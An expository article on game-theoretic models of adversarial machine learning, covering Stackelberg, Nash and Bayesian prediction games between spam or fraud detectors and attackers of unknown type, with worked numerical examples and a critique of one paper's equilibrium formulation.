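# Prediction games against an adversary whose type and payoffs are unknown

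## The game between a detector and an attacker of unknown type

A prediction game is a mathematical model of the contest between someone who trains a detector and someone who changes data to get past it. The detector may be a spam filter, a program that flags fraudulent card payments, or a monitor that looks for network intruders. It learns from past examples to sort new ones, and most learning methods assume that both follow the same statistical distribution. Adversaries break that assumption because they produce the new examples in reaction to the detector. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of fraudsters who find out that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several small ones. In a simulation from the same paper, a spammer added one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message, and the share of spam that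 a standard filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, with wide variation between runs.

The defender (she) runs the detector, and is called the learner when her action is fitting a model. The attacker (he) is also called the data generator. In early models, the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants and what he must give up to get it. Real defenders rarely know this, and the rest of the theory deals with what they can do without that knowledge.

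### Two cost functions

The simplest model of the contest is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side loses, the other gains. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) argued in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that this is often too pessimistic. A criminal who sends phishing mail wants to profit from stolen accounts, while an email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, so a filter designed for a sender who wants to do as much damage as possible will guard against attacks that a profit-seeker would never bother to make.

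So each player gets a separate cost function. The learner chooses a vector of weights w, which gives each message x a score w·x, and a positive score means spam. The data generator replaces each message xᵢ in the training sample with an altered version xᵢ′. In a common form of the model, with n messages, the learner's cost D and the data generator's cost A are

D(w, x′) = Σᵢ dᵢ · ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + λ · ½‖w‖²

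A(w, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ · m(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ · (1/n) · Σᵢ ½‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the true label of message i, ℓ and m are the losses the two players suffer from the filter's score, and dᵢ and aᵢ measure how much that message matters to each player. The λ term penalizes extreme weights. The ρ term penalizes editing, because a spammer who rewrites a message heavily may spoil its sales pitch. One data generator stands for all senders, honest and abusive, which already hides differences between them.

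*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) derives the optimal edit for a sender who wants low scores and cares equally about every message. He shifts each message by −w/ρ, where w is the filter's weight vector and ρ is a parameter of his cost function, so its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. Suppose ‖w‖² = 4 and a spam message scores 1. If ρ = 2, the score drops by 2, to −1, and the message gets through. If ρ = 8, it drops by only 0.5 and the filter still blocks the message. The defender's result therefore depends on the attacker's value of ρ. In the paper's email simulation, which used a somewhat different loss for the sender, he added about 15 words and deleted about 18 per spam message at ρ = 4. At ρ = 1024, he averaged fewer than one of each.

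### Moving at the same time or moving first

Each player's cost depends on the other's choice, so neither has a best action until the model specifies the order of moves. Brückner and colleagues have both players move simultaneously and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. At equilibrium, the learner's weights minimise her cost D given the sender's edits, and his edits minimise his cost A given her weights. Playing an equilibrium strategy is sensible only if both players know both cost functions and every available action, and both try to minimise their own costs. The equilibrium must also be unique, because players who aim at different equilibria can both end up with arbitrarily high costs.

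Brückner and Scheffer had studied the other order of play a year earlier. In a Stackelberg game, the learner commits to a filter, and the sender observes it before choosing his best response, the action that is optimal for him given hers. She predicts his response to each possible w, then picks the w that gives her the best outcome. If several responses are equally good for him, she assumes he will choose the one that is worst for her.

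A learner who commits to her weights first takes into account how the sender will respond to them, whereas one who moves simultaneously treats the edited mail as given and fits her weights to it. In the example above, doubling every weight doubles a message's score but quadruples the amount by which the sender lowers it, which gives a learner who moves first a reason to keep her weights small. The benefit of moving first depends on what the sender cares about. If he cares only about delivery and not about the score itself, doubling the weights changes nothing for him, because the filter still blocks the same messages.

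Neither order of play fits practice perfectly. Providers do not publish their filters, so it is pessimistic to assume that the sender sees the filter in full. He can still probe it by sending test messages, and Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner who plays the Nash strategy against such a sender loses her guarantees. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares an intruder who learns the exact placement of a network's protections, one who acts on a probabilistic belief about it, and one who plans without any information about it. The defender does not know which belief the second intruder holds.

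The order of play also changes what the players have to know. In simultaneous play, the sender must work out the filter from the learner's costs. If the learner commits to a filter first, the sender only has to look at it. The learner needs the sender's cost function in both games, and that is hard to get. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ by training filters on old emails and tuning them on newer ones. Changing ρ made almost no difference to performance on the newer emails, so they could not determine its value from them. They instead fixed ρ at 8 for one of their two game-based filters and at 2 for the other.

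### From unknown payoffs to a prior over types

If a defender does not know ρ and both sides move simultaneously, guessing ρ is not enough to determine her best filter. That filter depends on what the sender will do, which depends on the filter he expects, which depends on what he thinks she has guessed. Each player has beliefs about the other's payoffs, about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, identified this regress as the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

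Harsanyi's solution was to add a lottery before the game. Chance draws a type for each player, which is a full description of that player's private costs, resources and information. Each player sees only their own type, but both know the probabilities of the draw. This turns a game whose rules the players did not fully know into one whose rules they know completely. They lack only the other player's type, just as card players know the deck but not the other hand. Game theory already had tools for analyzing such games.

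The defender's prior is the probability she assigns to each attacker type before she sees any attack. In a Bayesian equilibrium, she minimises her expected loss under the prior and each type does what is best for him. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applied this to prediction games by putting a prior over the parameters of the attacker's goal.

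The two senders from the earlier example can serve as types. Suppose the defender's prior gives probability 1/4 to the sender who edits easily (ρ = 2) and 3/4 to the one who finds editing harder (ρ = 8), the odds that *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) uses for two adversary types in a small deterrence game. To keep the arithmetic short, the weights are fixed and the defender chooses only the score above which the filter blocks a message. With that threshold at 0, only the first sender gets his message through. Lowering it to −1.5 stops both senders but blocks some legitimate mail. Suppose her loss is 1 for a missed spam message and 0.4 for the blocked legitimate mail. Keeping the threshold at 0 has an expected loss of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25, which is less than 0.4, so she keeps it there. She would lower it only if she gave the first sender a probability above 0.4.

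Under the common-prior assumption in Harsanyi's lottery, both players know the same probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that players have such common knowledge in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Economists have also debated the assumption. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (online 2008), Morris asked why the profession accepts personal utilities but hesitates over truly personal probabilities. Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, distinguished consistent games, where all players' beliefs derive from one shared distribution, from inconsistent games, where no such distribution exists.

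Assuming a common prior rules out most combinations of beliefs that the defender and the attacker could hold about each other's type. Suppose each player has two possible types. Each type's belief about the other player can be written as one number, so there are four numbers in total. A common prior over the four combinations of types has only three free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so it cannot produce most sets of four beliefs. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved that the beliefs that do fit a common prior have measure zero, and Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, reached a similar conclusion using a topological notion of size.

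This objection does not apply to prediction games in which only the attacker has several types, because the defender holds a single belief about those types, and that belief can serve as the common prior. Hellman and Samet state their result for every type space with more than one player and more than one state, but by their own counting rule this case is an exception. The objection does apply if the attacker is unsure of the defender's costs or beliefs, because in Harsanyi's scheme his uncertainty gives the defender several types too. Even then, it matters much less if the defender commits first, because an attacker who can see the filter does not need to work out the odds behind it.

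### Four things a defender may not know

The lottery deals with one kind of ignorance by assuming that the defender is free of three others.

In this game, the defender does not know the attacker's payoffs. Harsanyi showed that uncertainty about payoffs can represent uncertainty about more than the attacker's goals. If the defender does not know whether the attacker has some tool, she can model an attacker without it as one who would get a terrible payoff from using it. A type can also include what the attacker knows, and this can reverse which defence is best. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad 2026, preprint) studies a detector that may decline to give a verdict on some queries. If the attacker already knows the detector, it should decline close calls, where small manipulations benefit him. The same rule is the worst possible choice against an attacker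 who is still trying to locate the boundary between the two verdicts, because he can infer from each refusal that the boundary is near.

She may also not know how likely each type is. Harsanyi suggested reading a player's subjective probabilities as estimates of long-run frequencies. A provider with years of labelled spam may have something close to such estimates, but a company facing its first targeted intrusion has no frequencies to estimate.

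The detector may also not know how the attacker decides. Harsanyi's players maximise expected payoff, but Brückner and Scheffer concede that a spam sender may instead follow rules of thumb from past experience and from experiments with the filter. An observer can easily confuse uncertainty about how the sender decides with uncertainty about the sender's payoffs. A light edit may come from a careful sender whose payoff falls sharply with more editing, or from a lazy one whose payoff would fall only a little. The two may react quite differently to a new filter.

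Finally, the defender's list of types may be incomplete. In Harsanyi's version of the lottery, chance draws a player from a population that contains every possible type. A defender who lists only two types gives every other type a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so no number of attacks can raise that probability above zero. She will therefore mistake an attacker of an unlisted type for an unusual example of a listed one.

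Defenders can respond to this uncertainty in three broad ways. They can average over a prior, as in the threshold example, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. They can define an uncertainty set, which contains the payoffs they consider possible but assigns them no probabilities, and choose the strategy whose highest loss over the set is lowest. In the example, this worst-case rule lowers the threshold, since 0.4 is less than 1. They can also learn from attacks. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) revises the odds of each attacker type after each detection, while *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025) re-estimates the payoffs themselves from sensor feedback.

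When a defender learns from past attacks, the attacker can manipulate what she learns. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) considers a defender who always plays what would have been best against past frequencies, and constructs a sequence of attacker types and attack intensities that repeatedly leads her to pick the wrong strategy.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

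A proof shows what follows if the defender's model is right, for instance that an equilibrium exists and is unique. It doesn't show whether real senders resemble the model, and it can contain mistakes. Kanzow found a flaw in the uniqueness proof that Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, and the three of them replaced the theorem in 2012.

When researchers simulate the attacker, they write its cost function, so they can measure how well a filter performs when the defender assumes the right function and how much worse it does when the defender assumes a wrong one. Brückner and colleagues used a simulated sender in one of their spam tests because they could not be certain that real senders play a Nash equilibrium. Such a test cannot show which types of attacker exist in practice or how common they are, because the researchers choose both.

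Experiments with human subjects are the best way to study how attackers decide, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can tell when a choice departs from the optimum. But those payoffs and the available actions are the experimenter's choices, and volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like professional criminals.

Only deployed systems face real attackers, and only they can reveal a type of attacker that nobody had listed. They are also the hardest to learn from, because nobody observes the attacker's payoffs, successful attacks may go unrecorded, and a log from one filter does not show what the same people would have done against another. Archived email has this last problem even though real spammers wrote the spam in it. Brückner and colleagues also tested their filters on messages in order of arrival, over several years in most of their collections, but those spammers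 were reacting to the filters of their own day and had never faced the ones being tested.

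## Regression against an attacker with unknown costs

In the threshold example, the defender had two options and each sender's edit was a fixed shift. A learner who fits a model has to choose a weight for every feature, and the attacker's best edit changes with those weights. Großhans and colleagues asked which model the learner should fit if she has a prior over the attacker's goal. They studied regression, in which the model predicts a number. A spam filter can be trained this way, with a target of 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.

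### The private weights

Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, later extended the game to other loss functions. With the usual penalties on large model weights and heavy editing, the two players' costs are

D(w, x′) = Σᵢ dᵢ · ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

A(w, x′, c) = Σᵢ cᵢ · m(w·xᵢ′, zᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

As before, w is the learner's weight vector, xᵢ′ is the altered version of example i, and yᵢ is its true value. The value the attacker wants the model to predict is zᵢ. The number cᵢ ≥ 0 measures how much he cares about getting that prediction, relative to the cost of editing. If cᵢ = 0, he leaves example i unchanged. The cᵢ form his private weight vector c, which both papers write as c_d, with d for "data generator".

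This vector replaces ρ, the penalty on editing in the earlier email game. Dividing the sender's cost function by ρ/2n doesn't change his choices, but it turns his weights aᵢ into cᵢ = 2n·aᵢ/ρ. A learner who doesn't know c may therefore be unsure how large the penalty on editing is, which messages matter most to the sender, or both.

She knows everything else in A, including the targets zᵢ. So the game covers uncertainty about how much the attacker wants his target prediction, but not about what that target is. An insurer who can't tell whether a client is trying to look richer or poorer would also need a prior over z.

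The learner's prior q is a probability distribution over c. The attacker knows his own c, so his strategy is a function σ that assigns a set of altered data to each possible value of c. In this notation, a Bayesian equilibrium is a pair (w⋆, σ⋆) with two properties:

- w⋆ minimises the learner's expected cost E_q[D(w, σ⋆(c))], taking σ⋆ as given.
- For almost every c, the altered data σ⋆(c) minimise A(w⋆, x′, c), taking w⋆ as given.

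The function σ depends on c but not on w, because the attacker never sees the model. To work out w⋆, he must know the learner's prior as well as her costs. If q puts all its probability on a single c, the Bayesian equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

With these cost functions and no joint limit on the attacker's edits, the learner needs only the separate distribution of each cᵢ, even if the weights on different messages are correlated. The attacker's best edit to message i depends only on cᵢ, and the learner's expected cost is a sum over messages. Suppose one determined spammer wrote either all of the spam or none of it. She would fit the same model if each message instead had the same chance of coming from a determined spammer, independently of the others.

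### How far the attacker moves an example

Under squared loss, the attacker's best response has an exact formula. He handles each example separately, so the subscript can go. He picks x′ to minimise

c(w·x′ − z)² + ‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives

x′ = x − c(w·x′ − z)w

so he moves the example along the direction of w and nowhere else. Any other movement would cost him something without changing the prediction. The unknown x′ still appears on both sides. Taking the product of both sides with w and rearranging gives the gap that remains between the prediction and his target:

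w·x′ − z = (w·x − z) / (1 + c‖w‖²)

Substituting this into the previous line gives his response:

x′ = x − c(w·x − z)w / (1 + c‖w‖²)

The middle step shows that the attacker divides the gap between the honest prediction and his target by 1 + c‖w‖². If ‖w‖ = 1, he removes four-fifths of the gap at c = 4 and two-thirds at c = 2. He never overshoots the target, unlike the sender in the earlier email example, who wanted the lowest score he could get. Larger model weights help him because each unit of editing then moves the prediction further.

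These fractions also show why a learner can't replace her prior with its mean. Suppose c is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The two types remove 0% and 80% of the gap, for a mean of 40%, while an attacker with the mean weight of 2 removes 67%.

### One message and two possible attackers

The smallest version of the game has a single spam message with one feature. Let x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, so the learner wants to predict 1 and the attacker wants her to predict 0. Her loss weight d is 1, her ridge penalty λ is 0.1, and c is again 0 or 4 with equal odds. The type with c = 0 leaves the message at x′ = 1. The type with c = 4 changes it to x′ = 1/(1 + 4w²), which we call a.

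The learner takes both versions of the message as given and minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½(aw − 1)² + 0.1w²

Her best reply is w = (1 + a)/(1.2 + a²). At equilibrium, both this equation and a = 1/(1 + 4w²) hold, which gives w ≈ 0.97 and a ≈ 0.21. The model then predicts 0.97 for the unaltered message and 0.20 for the altered one, and her expected cost is about 0.41. Most of this cost comes from the altered message, which she has little chance of scoring correctly.

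Suppose she ignores the spread of her prior and computes the Nash equilibrium for c = 2, which describes an attacker of medium strength who doesn't exist. She expects every copy of the message to arrive at x′ ≈ 0.20 and raises her weight to w ≈ 1.42 to compensate. When the real types respond to that weight, the unaltered message scores 1.42, far above the correct value of 1, and the altered one still scores only 0.16. Her expected cost is about 0.65, more than 50% higher than at the Bayesian equilibrium.

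### Finding the equilibrium by refitting

The same two steps work with many features. Given weights w, the learner can compute how each type would alter the data. Given those alterations, her problem under squared loss reduces to ridge regression, using the averages over the prior of xᵢ′ and of the products of its entries. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a w that is unchanged after both steps.

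Großhans and colleagues based their algorithm on this fixed-point property. For their spam experiments, Guo and colleagues ran it for 20 updates and approximated the attacker's exact response with a first-order (linear) Taylor expansion. They call the algorithm a heuristic because nobody has proved that it converges.

In the one-message game, the plain version, with exact responses and full refitting, settles almost at once. Starting from w = 0.76, the next values are 1.01, 0.97 and 0.97. If the learner is instead certain that c is 4, the game also has exactly one equilibrium, at w ≈ 1.21, but refitting doesn't converge to it. Starting from 1.3, the weight swings up and down by growing amounts until it alternates between about 0.89 and 1.52. A high weight leads the attacker to edit the message heavily. In this example, the learner's best reply to heavy editing is a low weight, which leads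 the attacker to edit less. In the game with two types, the unaltered message damps these swings.

Whether the equilibrium is unique is a separate question from whether an algorithm converges. Großhans and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for a unique Bayesian equilibrium under squared losses. Their theorems also require each private weight to have a finite mean under the prior, which rules out priors that give too much probability to extremely determined attackers. Guo and colleagues describe the uniqueness condition as the squared-loss case of monotonicity, a more general property.

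### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Guo and colleagues also wanted results for other losses, such as the logistic loss, which suits yes-or-no questions like whether an email is spam better than squared loss does. These results require assumptions about the game's structure, because earlier work they cite shows that deciding whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-hard in general.

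The structure they use is convexity. Each player's cost must be smooth and convex in that player's own action, and the sets of allowed actions must be closed and convex. If a cost function is convex and no small move lowers it, then no large move does either. So it is enough to check slopes. A pair (w⋆, σ⋆) is a Bayesian equilibrium if and only if, for every alternative pair (w, σ),

E_q[ ⟨w − w⋆, ∇_w D(w⋆, σ⋆(c))⟩ + ⟨σ(c) − σ⋆(c), ∇_x′ A(w⋆, σ⋆(c), c)⟩ ] ≥ 0

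The first product is the slope of the learner's cost as she starts to move from w⋆ towards w. The second is the slope of the attacker's cost as he starts to move from σ⋆(c) towards σ(c). The condition requires the expected sum of these slopes never to be negative. This also covers each player separately, since the alternatives include changing only w or only σ. A condition of this form is called a variational inequality. Here it can have infinitely many dimensions, because σ must specify a full set of altered data for each value of c, and c may have infinitely many values.

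They also require the attacker's squared gradient to have a finite mean under the prior, and describe this as slightly weaker than the finite means that Großhans and colleagues assumed. For squared loss it is stronger. The attacker's gradient contains c, so its square contains c², and c can have a finite mean under the prior while c² has an infinite one.

This reformulation is useful because mathematicians already know a lot about when variational inequalities have solutions. Here β is a pair (w, σ), and T(β) is the two gradients stacked together. Most of the theory depends on how T(β) changes with β. In the table, β and β′ are any two different pairs, and the products and distances are averages over the prior.

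| Property of T | Requirement for all β ≠ β′ | Also needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≥ 0 | Bounded actions, or costs that rise steeply enough far away | At least one equilibrium |
| Strictly monotone | the same product > 0 | The same | Exactly one equilibrium |
| λ-strongly monotone | the same product ≥ λ‖β − β′‖² | No bound on actions | Exactly one equilibrium |

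(The λ in the last row is a new constant and not the ridge penalty.)

With one player and one variable, T is the slope of the cost curve. T is monotone if the slope never decreases, which means the curve is convex. It is strongly monotone if the slope rises at no less than a fixed rate, so the curve bends at least as sharply as some parabola. With two players, convexity in each player's own action isn't enough for monotonicity, because each player's move also changes the slope the other faces. Each player's own curvature must outweigh these cross-effects. In some games the cross-effects cancel, which makes the condition easier to meet.

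To prove uniqueness, suppose β and β′ are both equilibria. Then ⟨T(β), β′ − β⟩ ≥ 0 because β is an equilibrium, and ⟨T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≥ 0 because β′ is one. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≤ 0. Under strict monotonicity, this product is positive whenever β and β′ differ, so they must be equal.

Monotonicity is sufficient for these results but far from necessary, and the one-message game doesn't have it. Compare the point where w and both versions of x′ are 0 with the point where w = 0.2 and both versions are 0.1. The learner's slope changes by −0.156 between them, and the slopes of the two attacker types change by 0.2 and 0.232. The product in the table is therefore

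0.2 × (−0.156) + ½ × 0.1 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.232 = −0.0096

which is negative. Yet the game has only one equilibrium. The learner's best reply (1 + a)/(1.2 + a²) lies between 0.83 and 1.04 for any a from 0 to 1, and within that range it falls as w rises, so it can equal w only once.

A larger ridge penalty would not make this game monotone as long as w and x′ can be arbitrarily large. If w and both types' x′ start at t, and w then rises slightly while both versions of x′ fall by the same small amount, the product contains a negative term that grows like t². For large t, this term outweighs any fixed penalty. The same argument applies to squared losses in general. Guo and colleagues give squared losses with unlimited actions as their first example of the game, but their monotonicity theorems can't cover that example without added bounds. The monotonicity inequality holds for all pairs of points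 close enough to the equilibrium at w ≈ 0.97, so a game with actions bounded to that neighbourhood would satisfy it.

### A finite list of types

If the prior contains only K types, the attacker's strategy is a list of K altered data sets, one for each type, rather than a function over a continuum. With n examples and m features, each data set has mn entries and the learner has m weights, so there are m + mnK unknowns. The one-message game has 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 3 unknowns, which are w and the two versions of x′. A modest filter with 50 features, 500 training messages and 10 attacker types has 250,050.

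Guo and colleagues designed an algorithm whose cost per round doesn't grow with K. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one type at random, using the prior probabilities.
2. Move the learner's weights a small step down the slope of her cost against that type's current edits. If the step leaves the allowed set, go to the nearest allowed point.
3. Move that type's edits a small step down the slope of his own cost, using the weights from before step 2, and leave every other type's edits alone.

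The steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. If the game is strongly monotone and the allowed actions are bounded, the expected squared distance from the unique equilibrium is at most a constant divided by t. Ten times as many rounds therefore make the bound on the distance itself about three times smaller. Guo and colleagues note that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general without assuming that the slopes change smoothly. The guarantee also depends on choosing an initial step size that suits the strong-monotonicity constant, which someone fitting a real filter may not know.

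The paper gives a second algorithm for priors with infinitely many types. It converges to the equilibrium under strict monotonicity, but the paper proves no convergence rate. The algorithm needs a single limit on how fast the slopes can change that holds for every possible weight c. Under squared loss, the attacker's slope changes faster as c increases, so no such limit exists if the prior allows arbitrarily large weights. A user would then have to cut the prior off at some maximum weight.

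### Equation 9 and the order of moves

Guo and colleagues tested neither algorithm. In their spam experiments they used a shortcut that applies when the attacker has squared loss. His response then has the exact formula derived above, so they inserted it into the learner's cost and minimised the result over w alone. Their equation 9, in the notation used here, is

min over w of E_q[ Σᵢ dᵢ · ℓ(w·xᵢ′(w, cᵢ), yᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

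where xᵢ′(w, cᵢ) is the attacker's best response to w. The attraction is obvious. The altered data disappear from the list of unknowns, leaving only the m weights, and a computer can estimate the expectation by drawing random values of c from the prior.

Equation 9 gives the solution to a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits first, although Guo and colleagues write that computing a Bayesian equilibrium reduces to this problem. The edits in equation 9 change whenever the learner considers a different w, as if the attacker could see each candidate model and respond to it. In their definition of equilibrium, she chooses w with σ⋆ fixed.

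In the one-message game, equation 9 asks for the w that minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½(w/(1 + 4w²) − 1)² + 0.1w²

The answer is w ≈ 0.76, with an expected cost of about 0.38. This isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the learner can lower her cost by changing only her own weight. Against w = 0.76, the type with c = 4 sets x′ ≈ 0.30. If his edit stays there, raising her weight to 1.01 cuts her cost from 0.38 to 0.34.

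The cause is an extra term in the derivative. When w changes in equation 9, the learner's cost changes directly and also through the attacker's response:

dD/dw = ∂D/∂w + (∂D/∂x′)(dx′/dw)

An equilibrium requires only the first term to have an expected value of zero, while Equation 9 requires this of the whole sum. At w ≈ 0.97, the first term vanishes but the second is about 0.26, so a learner who can commit gains by reducing her weight. The prediction for the altered message, w/(1 + 4w²), peaks at w = 0.5 and then falls, because the attacker's extra editing more than cancels her extra weight. In the simultaneous game, she treats the altered message as fixed, so a higher weight seems to raise that prediction.

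The next table gives the learner's expected cost for four choices of w under both orders of play. In one column, each type responds to the weight the learner chose. In the other, each type expects the Bayesian equilibrium and edits accordingly.

| How she chooses | w | Cost if attackers see w | Cost if attackers expect 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (equation 9) | 0.76 | 0.383 | 0.441 |
| Ridge regression, ignoring attackers | 0.91 | 0.398 | 0.415 |
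| Bayesian equilibrium | 0.97 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| Nash equilibrium for c = 2 | 1.42 | 0.648 | 0.538 |

Each method is best under its own order of play. If the attackers can't see the model and expect the equilibrium, a learner who uses equation 9 has a loss of 0.441, when she could have had 0.412. If they can see it, even ordinary ridge regression, which ignores attackers, does slightly better than the equilibrium. The equilibrium learner raises her weight to make up for the edits, and attackers who see the higher weight make more edits. These figures come from a single message and a small ridge penalty, so the ranking of ordinary ridge regression may not be typical.

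Other researchers make the same substitution and describe it as commitment. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, treat adversarial regression as a game in which the attacker moves after seeing the model, and their gradients include the effect of w on his response. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study squared losses with one attacker whose costs the learner knows. They insert his response in the same way and call the solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. The word "equilibrium" may cause some of the confusion, since Naveiro and Ríos Insua also call the commitment solution a Nash equilibrium. That is correct for the sequential game, where the attacker's strategy specifies a response to every possible w, but not for the game Guo and colleagues define, where his strategy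 depends only on c.

A small change would make their method search for the Bayesian equilibrium. At each step, the program would compute the attacker's response to the current w, hold the altered data constant while taking the derivative, and recompute the data after updating the weights. In the one-message game, small enough steps lead to w ≈ 0.97. They also lead to w ≈ 1.21 when c is known to be 4, a case in which full refitting oscillates forever.

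## Detection when the defender may use any classifier

The regression games fix the form of the model, so no set of weights will reproduce the best detector if it has a different form. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes this restriction. The defender may use any rule that separates attacks from legitimate traffic, but she still has only a prior over the attacker's payoffs.

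### The game

A vector v lists the features of one message or payment, and V is the finite set of all possible vectors. A classifier labels each vector as an attack, which the defender flags, or as legitimate, which she lets through. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2^20 vectors, or about a million, and therefore 2^(2^20) possible classifiers.

Attacks make up a share p_a of the traffic, and each comes from type i with prior probability p_i. Legitimate traffic follows a fixed distribution P₀. The attacker can choose any vector v, whereas the spammer in the earlier games had to edit an original message. If a heavy disguise would spoil the attacker's message, that vector is worth less to him. A type-i attacker gains U_i^u(v) if v goes undetected and loses U_i^d(v) if the defender detects it. The defender's payoff from each attack is the negative of the attacker's, and she also loses C_fa(v) for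 each false alarm. The two move simultaneously. Only the attacker knows his type, but both players know everything else about the game.

In a small example of the game, a bank sees card payments of three sizes. It believes that half of all thieves are spenders, who want the money, and half are testers, who make a payment to check that a stolen card works before selling it. Testers prefer small payments because the owner is less likely to notice them. Neither type gains or loses anything if the bank stops the payment.

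| Payment | Spender's gain (€) | Tester's gain (€) | Cost of flagging all honest payments of this size (€ per attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 80 | 28 |
| Medium | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Large | 400 | 10 | 120 |

The last column is C_fa(v) × P₀(v) × (1 − p_a)/p_a, which spreads the false alarms over the number of attacks.

### Why the defender has to randomise

Suppose the bank always flags large payments and nothing else. Spenders then switch to medium ones. No thief makes large payments any more, so flagging them catches nobody and costs €120 per attack. The bank would then rather stop flagging them, but if it does, the spenders return to large payments. Any fixed rule that flags some payments and passes others has this problem, because thieves avoid what the bank is certain to flag. A fixed rule can be an equilibrium only in extreme cases, such as when false alarms are so cheap that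 the bank flags everything.

So the defender picks a classifier at random. That seems to require a probability for every possible classifier, but an attacker who sends v cares only about his total chance of being caught. Call this π(v), the combined probability of all the classifiers that flag v. His expected gain is

U_i^u(v) × (1 − π(v)) − U_i^d(v) × π(v) = U_i^u(v) − π(v) × (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))

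The expected cost of false alarms also depends only on π. The defender therefore needs to choose only one number per vector, instead of one per classifier.

The defender can produce any π with a single random draw. She picks t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every vector v with π(v) ≥ t. A vector with π(v) = 0.75 is then flagged with probability 0.75.

### From a million numbers to one per type

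A million detection probabilities are still too many. Roussillon and Loiseau reduced them further by asking how much each type should be allowed to gain. Let G_i be the most that the defender lets type i expect from any attack. Then for every v,

U_i^u(v) − π(v) × (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)) ≤ G_i

If an attacker always does better undetected than detected, the sum in brackets is positive, and rearranging gives

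π(v) ≥ (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))

This has to hold for every type, so π(v) must be at least as large as the highest of these fractions. It can't be negative either. Since more flagging only adds false alarms, the defender chooses the smallest value that meets all the conditions:

π_G(v) = max{0, max_i (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))}

With m types, she now has to find only the m numbers G₁, …, G_m, however many features she uses. She chooses them to minimise

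p_a Σᵢ p_i G_i + (1 − p_a) Σ_v C_fa(v) P₀(v) π_G(v)

Stricter limits reduce the first term, the defender's loss from attacks, but increase the second, her loss from false alarms. The total is convex in G, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

In the example, the best limits are €100 for spenders and €40 for testers. The bank flags half of the small payments, no medium ones and three-quarters of the large ones. A spender then expects €100 from either a medium or a large payment, and a tester expects €40 from either a small or a medium one. The bank's expected cost is €174 per attack, made up of €70 in fraud and €104 in false alarms. No weighted sum of the amount could produce this pattern of flagging small and large payments but passing medium ones.

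The thieves also randomise. At equilibrium, 60% of spenders' payments are large and 40% are medium, while 70% of testers' payments are small and 30% are medium. With these shares, the bank does equally well whether or not it flags a small or large payment. If spenders made large payments any more often, the bank would flag every large payment.

The proof that this method finds the best strategy must allow for combinations of limits that no strategy can produce. If the bank held spenders to €10, it would have to flag half of the small payments, and testers could then get no more than €40. Testers could never reach a limit of €80, so the formula above would overstate the bank's cost. Roussillon and Loiseau handle this in two steps. First, they show that for any limits G, using π_G costs at most what the formula gives. Second, they show that any strategy π costs at least what the formula gives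 for the gains attackers actually achieve against π. The lowest value of the formula is therefore the lowest cost the defender can guarantee.

The limits depend on the prior. If only 20% of thieves are testers, the best limits become €20 for spenders and €80 for testers, and the bank stops flagging small payments. Roussillon and Loiseau saw a similar effect in an artificial game with 101 vectors and two types with opposite preferences. When the second type's share fell from 50% to 5%, it could use more rewarding attacks, while the first type was limited to less rewarding ones.

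### Thresholds and VC dimension

Once the defender knows π_G, the random draw of t gives her a family of classifiers that each flag everything with π_G above some threshold. By the paper's main theorem, she can achieve her equilibrium payoff with these alone. The bank needs three of the eight possible classifiers: one that flags small and large payments (used with probability 0.5), one that flags only large payments (0.25), and one that flags nothing (0.25). If the payoffs are linear in the features, each threshold classifier consists of one linear classifier per attacker type and flags a message if any of them does.

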